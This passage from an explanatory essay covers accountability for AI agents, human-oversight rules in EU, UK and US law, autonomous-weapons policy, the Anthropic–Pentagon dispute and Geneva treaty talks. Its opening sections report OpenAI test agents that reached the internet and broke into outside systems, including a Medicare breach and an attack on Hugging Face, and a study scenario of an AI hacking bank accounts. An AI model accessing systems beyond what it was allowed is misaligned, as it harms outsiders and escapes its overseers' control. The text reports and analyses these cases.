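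But people can learn from an incident only if they hear about it. When the Medicare agent acted, OpenAI's records already contained evidence that other agents had reached the internet, and one team had seen some of it. The records of the Medicare breach then went unread for almost eight weeks, and the attack on Hugging Face took place during that time. Other companies knew nothing about the earlier evidence or the Medicare breach. An organisation that doesn't read its own records could have known much more than it did, which is usually enough to meet the knowledge condition. A competitor with no access to those records has a much better excuse.

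Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events. Those who had been told the outcome thought it had been more predictable than the others did. Anyone who reads about the alert of 27 June already knows what came next, but the staff on call had to judge it without that knowledge, alongside whatever else was happening that day.

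Developers may foresee a kind of harm without being able to prevent it while continuing as before. OpenAI closed one route in early July, and the agents soon found another. According to Infobae, Kwon said that the new alarm allowed OpenAI to tell the government of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. That is far better than twelve weeks, but the break-in still happened. OpenAI could always have avoided the risk by not running the agents, but it would have lost tests that it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. The control condition is therefore usually met, and the remaining question is whether the test was worth the risk to outsiders who had not agreed to it.

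### Whom people count as the cause

Jurors and judges often have to use common sense to decide what was foreseeable and who caused a harm. The experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* give some idea of how people make these judgements about AI agents. Participants in Britain and the United States read about a user who asks an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking into bank accounts. They rated each party from 0 to 100. On average, the 50 people in the first study rated the AI 80 as a cause of the harm and the user 42. They also blamed the AI more (78 to 45) and thought it was better able to foresee the result.

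In a second study, participants who read that the user had asked for the hacking rated the user at 82 as a cause and the AI at 62. It made no significant difference whether the AI chose only the method or also the goal. When an AI instead told a person to make money and the person decided to hack the banks, the person scored 92 and the AI 25. People seem to judge whoever chose the crime most harshly, and to judge a human more harshly than a machine for the same choice.

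Participants treated the developer as an important cause. Their ratings of it were about the same whether it had found the danger in tests and released the system anyway or had never run the tests. Adding the developer to the story lowered the ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the AI. When the developer had ignored its own tests, participants thought it was the party best able to foresee the outcome. The paper suggests that they may have been thinking of the general danger of attacks on banks rather than this particular attack, which is how negligence law usually treats foreseeability.

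However, both versions of the developer had been careless, so the study cannot show how people would judge a careful developer whose system surprises everyone, which is the case the gap argument is about. The stories also made clear who had done what, but real investigators may need months to find that out.

When the story divided the AI into a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, the user's rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing. A defendant could apparently look less responsible just by describing its AI in more parts.

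### Inquiries and a proposed offence

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face attack, and other states asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Australia's inquiries have gone further, though they have mostly proposed new rules. In October, a parliamentary committee advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate government review. The government published the recommendations but not the findings, according to *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a blog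 that follows AI incidents. The recommendation the blog quotes is only to "consider" making companies report incidents, although some headlines said that Australia would force them to. The government plans a new regulator, and as of December it expected to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

OpenAI will probably not face any penalty in Australia. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a compilation of news reports, says that the agent broke no current law and that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. A criminal court therefore seems unlikely to rule on who was at fault.

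The review also asked officials to consider a new offence of failing to prevent harm. Developing a model that does harmful things could become a crime if the developer took no reasonable steps to prevent them, according to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, which cites the *Guardian*. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they did not know "the computer was loaded". Under such an offence, a prosecutor would not need to show that anyone at the company had predicted a particular break-in. But a court would still have to decide which steps were reasonable, and that depends on which kinds of harm developers knew about at the time.

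Compulsory reporting would help with this, because once one company reported an incident, every other company ought to know about it. It could also conflict with the new offence, since a company that reports a break-in may be providing evidence to prosecutors. HeadTopics reports that companies are expected to get some protection from penalties if they report promptly. Without that protection, a developer that found something alarming in its records would have a good reason to stop checking them.

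## What counts as a human decision in law and in war

The offence Australia is considering would punish companies for what they failed to do before an agent caused harm. Other rules require a person to take part in the decision. The European Union has had such a rule for matters such as loans and job applications since 2018, and the American military has had one for weapons since 2012. Neither rule specifies how much human judgement is enough.

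A clerk who confirms a computer's refusal of a loan takes part in the decision, and so does an officer who launches a drone that will find its own target. How much their judgement counts depends on where in the process they act, how much information and time they have, and whether they can refuse. Ana, for example, acted at the right point and could refuse a payment, but twelve seconds for each invoice was too little time, and she probably lacked the information.

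### Refused by a credit score

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, the person has explicitly consented, or a law allows it and protects the person's interests. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side, and contest the result.

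A bank could try to get around the word "solely" by paying somebody to click "confirm" after every refusal. European data protection authorities rejected this in guidelines they revised in 2018, where they required the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, when drivers challenged Uber's decision to shut them out of its app for alleged fraud. Uber said that its employees had been involved, but the court found that Uber had not shown their role to be much more than symbolic.

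A case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, raised a harder problem. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores. A lender refused an applicant, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in outline but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

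The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case reported that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low. The judges were also concerned that, if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

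So a decision doesn't become human because a person passes on a result that a machine produced earlier. The judgment did not ban credit scores, since one of the exceptions may apply. The Court left it to the German court to examine whether German law provided a valid exception.

The Court also gave no figure for "strongly". Suppose a bank's clerks refuse 970 of every 1,000 applicants who score below a cutoff. They may be following the score, or they may be reading every file and finding that the score is usually right; the refusal rate is the same either way. A more informative test would be to slip in some files that combine a wrongly low score with good evidence of a steady income, and count how many the clerks approve.

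In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of the cases in which fully automated decisions are allowed. Its draft would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. That would widen the exception considerably, because a person could make almost any decision about a loan.

### An explanation for a €10 contract

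A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her credit as too weak. She wanted to know why, and the data protection regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice explained what that phrase means in February 2025.

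The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither the formula nor a detailed list of every step in the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, for instance that she would have passed if she had lived at her present address for two more years. If the agency considers some of the information a trade secret, it must show that information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

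This gives the customer something to dispute, which the parents at Hill Road never had. It can also work for a system too complex for anyone to follow, because the agency can change one piece of data and see what happens to the score. But she learns only what would have changed the result, and she may still think that how long someone has lived at an address is a poor reason to refuse them a telephone.

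A reviewer also needs information, as rules adopted by California's privacy agency in 2025 make unusually clear. The rules cover businesses that let technology replace people in important decisions, including those about jobs and loans, and give them until January 2027 to comply. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

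California's 2026 law against firing by AI alone addresses one of the decisions people fear most. But it has the same weakness as the word "solely" in Article 22, because an employer can get around it by adding a manager who always agrees with the software. An earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, tried to address this. An employer that relied mainly on software to dismiss someone would have needed a person to review the output and gather other information, such as the worker's evaluations or samples of their work. That approach is better because a manager who sees only the software's output has no basis for disagreeing with it.

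### Authority to disagree

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to design high-risk systems, which include many of those used for credit, hiring and public benefits, so that people can effectively oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Another article requires whoever uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

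Article 14 therefore lets the supervisor refuse a decision but does not generally require her to approve each one. The degree of oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and how people use it. The article's one precise requirement is for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although a law may waive this for the police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. The two people may still make the same mistake if they both rely on the same blurred photograph.

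None of this binds the makers of high-risk systems yet. The duties were originally due to apply to most such systems in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts and medical devices.

The United Kingdom has loosened its own version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers may specify in regulations what does and doesn't qualify. This distinction matters less than it used to because an organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it informs the person,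 lets them object, and provides human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

A person therefore often reviews the decision only after it has been made, and only if somebody complains. This can work well for an applicant who knows that a bank has refused her and has the energy to argue. Michigan's experience suggests that many people never challenge the decision. Reviewers there later reversed tens of thousands of fraud findings, all in cases where the claimant had not appealed.

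None of these rules sets a minimum time for review. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing 60 workers for low output, and a manager has four hours to go through the list. She has the authority to reject any recommendation, and she acts before anyone loses a job. But she has only four minutes per worker, which is hardly enough to find out that one was ill in March and that another trains new staff. A duty to consider other relevant information therefore indirectly requires her to take time, and a court could find a breach by dividing her hours by the number of names.

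### Judgement before the launch

The AI Act does not apply to systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes. The main American rule for such systems is Directive 3000.09, a 2012 Pentagon policy last updated in January 2023. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further help from an operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes the directive's categories according to the person's place in the loop. A person is out of the loop with an autonomous weapon, on the loop with an operator-supervised one, and in the loop with a semi-autonomous one, which attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

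The directive requires all weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. It doesn't require manual control of the weapon or a person in the loop, so nobody has to approve each shot. Once people have assessed the surroundings and launched the weapon, it may operate by itself.

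Suppose Major Reyes sends a drone to patrol a valley for two hours and destroy any air-defence radar it finds. She decides before the launch, using what she knows about the valley and how the drone performed in tests, and will not see the particular radar before the drone strikes it. She may have had a day to plan and could have refused to send the drone, though she may be unable to call it back. She may well exercise more judgement than an operator who is closer to the attack but has only five seconds to approve each target on a screen.

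The best defence of the American standard is that the right level of human judgement depends on the circumstances. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the United States said in 2016 that the standard was deliberately vague for this reason. A ship's crew has seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, and over open sea there may be no civilians nearby. Bombing a building in a city calls for a different procedure. The Pentagon could, however, say what it considers appropriate in each of these situations. Until it does, it will be hard to show that anyone has fallen below the standard.

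Under civil law, an automatic suspension of benefits would not count as a human decision just because a manager had chosen the cut-off for claims in general. The major has also decided only about radars in general, yet under the directive that can count as human judgement over the use of force.

One reason for the difference is that armies have never had to consider each enemy individually, whereas a bank has a file on each applicant. However, an applicant can contest a refusal afterwards and a mistaken suspension can be reversed, but someone killed by a strike can't contest it, so in war all the useful judgement has to come before the harm. This doesn't require a person to approve every target, but it does require a general decision to have narrow limits on area, time and type of target.

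### A formation that breaks up

It is not always clear whether a person has selected a target. The directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search for the tanks one by one, it is doubtful whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected.

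The longer the delay and the larger the search area, the less her selection determines what the drone attacks. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel 10 kilometres in twenty minutes, so it could be anywhere in an area of more than 300 square kilometres (π × 10²). Other vehicles in that area may look similar to the drone. If she has authorised it to attack anything there that resembles a tank, she has selected a description rather than a target, and the weapon is in practice autonomous.

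A weapon's category also depends on what an army lets it do. Just Security reports that the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, but that the company's chief executive says an operator still makes the final decision to attack. An army could change that practice without buying a new drone. Agreements on autonomous weapons are therefore hard to verify, because inspecting a drone shows what it can do but not how soldiers use it.

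### From starting attacks to stopping them

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. A week later, Senator Gallego's office (2026) sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a letter listing some of the directive's existing safeguards. The Pentagon checks that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographical area, allow people to end their use, and resist enemy manipulation. Gallego worried that a hasty revision would weaken these checks and lead to deaths among civilians and American troops. The 90 days ended in early September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version. A 2023 law requires it to tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days.

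In April, the Pentagon had already approved a revision of the military's targeting doctrine, which sets out how the armed forces decide what to fire at. It did not announce the change, according to a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems".

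The chapter is a forecast, not an order. The doctrine also warns the military against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for complying with the law of war. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

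The person's role would still change a great deal. Like Ana when she is on the loop, an operator who can only stop attacks has to notice a mistake in time, and the experiments on automation bias give little reason to expect that she usually will.

Speed can undermine human judgement even when a person starts every attack. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Guardian*, mentions investigative media reports that the American military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If that is right, and each decision needs five minutes of review, the military would need more than 80 people reviewing targets at every moment. With ten people, each target would get 36 seconds. A human would be in the loop in both cases, and the directive gives no figure that would rule out a 36-second review.

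More automation could also give the reviewers better information. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software might compare each target with public maps and pass anything odd to a person. Machines would then be used to find the cases that need a person's time, rather than to shorten the time spent on every case.

The Pentagon is meanwhile organising for more autonomous warfare. In September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

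### Anthropic and "all lawful uses"

If the law and the directive do not specify how much human judgement is required, a supplier may try to set a requirement by contract. Anthropic did this with Claude, the AI model that American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Its terms for the military prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

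Anthropic's argument about weapons mainly concerned reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but said current AI was not reliable enough to power fully autonomous ones. The company also argued that AI allows surveillance that existing laws did not anticipate, so a use could be lawful and still unacceptable.

The Pentagon held that the military decides how to fight, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. This is a serious argument, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. The Pentagon also feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. Still, the restriction was only a contract term. The district court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the military used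 the model. The Congressional Research Service noted in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any leading AI model in an autonomous weapon.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. When it refused, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a risk to the military's supply chain. He based the designation on two statutes, so Anthropic had to fight it in two courts.

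On 27 August the district court in California ruled for Anthropic, holding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The judge accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, but found no real basis for treating Anthropic as a saboteur. She noted that shortly before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

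A month later the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. According to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the judges did not dispute that the statute in the California case requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. They held that the statute before them requires only a reasonable belief that the product is a risk, whatever its maker intends. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing such a risk.

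That support included an incident in which Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at another agency. The California court had given the incident little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The appeals court also relied on evidence that Anthropic had called a potential military operation a breach of its terms, but Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it was enough for the court that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, although the government no longer claimed that the company could manipulate the military version after deployment.

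Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from administrations of both parties supported the request in October (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*), but three cases are not much to base a forecast on.

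The two courts dealt with free speech, fair procedure and the rules for buying software, and neither had to decide how much human judgement the use of force requires. If Anthropic wins, suppliers will be safer when they refuse such uses, but the Pentagon can still buy from one that accepts them. A contract is therefore weak protection for the people a weapon might kill, who are not parties to it and cannot enforce it.

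### Two more years in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on what a new instrument might contain. Their report requires control and human judgement, but at a meeting the following week Italy's delegate noted that people may exercise these "directly or indirectly", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A commander who launches a weapon and never sees its target could presumably claim to exercise them indirectly.

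An earlier draft had gone further, with specific measures on how people should exercise judgement and control in practice. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep them. Negotiators removed some of that detail in the last week of talks. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgement, and Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. The experts reached agreement partly by leaving open how much human judgement is enough.

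The convention's members met in November to decide what to do with the report. Most wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty, but the conference ended early on 21 November by giving the experts another two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. In 2028 the experts are to recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The mandate avoids the word "negotiate" because some delegations would not accept it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

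Russia argued in September that existing law fully applies to these weapons and that there was no convincing case for further restrictions. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful, much as Arkin hoped, and that each state should choose its own methods of control. The United States wanted more time to work out how existing rules apply and when armies should review modified weapons. India warned against stigmatising new technology and asked others to remember that states face different threats.

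Existing law requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions addresses some of these duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which seems to assume human decision-makers. But it doesn't say how close to the attack they must be, or how much they must know about the target. Two states could both claim to obey the law even if one approves each target and the other approves only an area, such as a valley, where a weapon may strike. Austria similarly warned that differing national interpretations could undermine the law.

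The Red Cross wants two further rules because it doubts that a general duty of judgement will be enough. One would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or that target people. The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians, the wounded or surrendering soldiers, and it fears that police forces and criminals would get hold of them too. The other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would exclude a civilian bus, which may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers but may be taking children to school an hour later.

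These proposals would make the person's distance from the attack matter less. Major Reyes could still send her drone to hunt radars, which are always military, but not armed men. An army could apply this rule without first defining meaningful control. However, the rule might forbid a weapon even where that weapon would make fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

Reports differ on where some governments stand. Bot Mutiny lists France among the states that resisted a binding law, but in the September transcript France accepts that the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument. Diplomats quoted in the same summary accused Russia of deliberately obstructing the November talks but thought the Americans were looking for a compromise.

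Every member of the convention has to agree, so the two-year process will produce a binding protocol only if Russia and the United States accept one. Supporters could go to the UN General Assembly instead, where 163 states voted in committee in October for negotiating an instrument. South Africa and South Korea warned against splitting the talks between different forums. The 1997 treaty against landmines is a precedent for working outside the convention. States tired of deadlock in Geneva negotiated it within about a year, and most countries have joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did.
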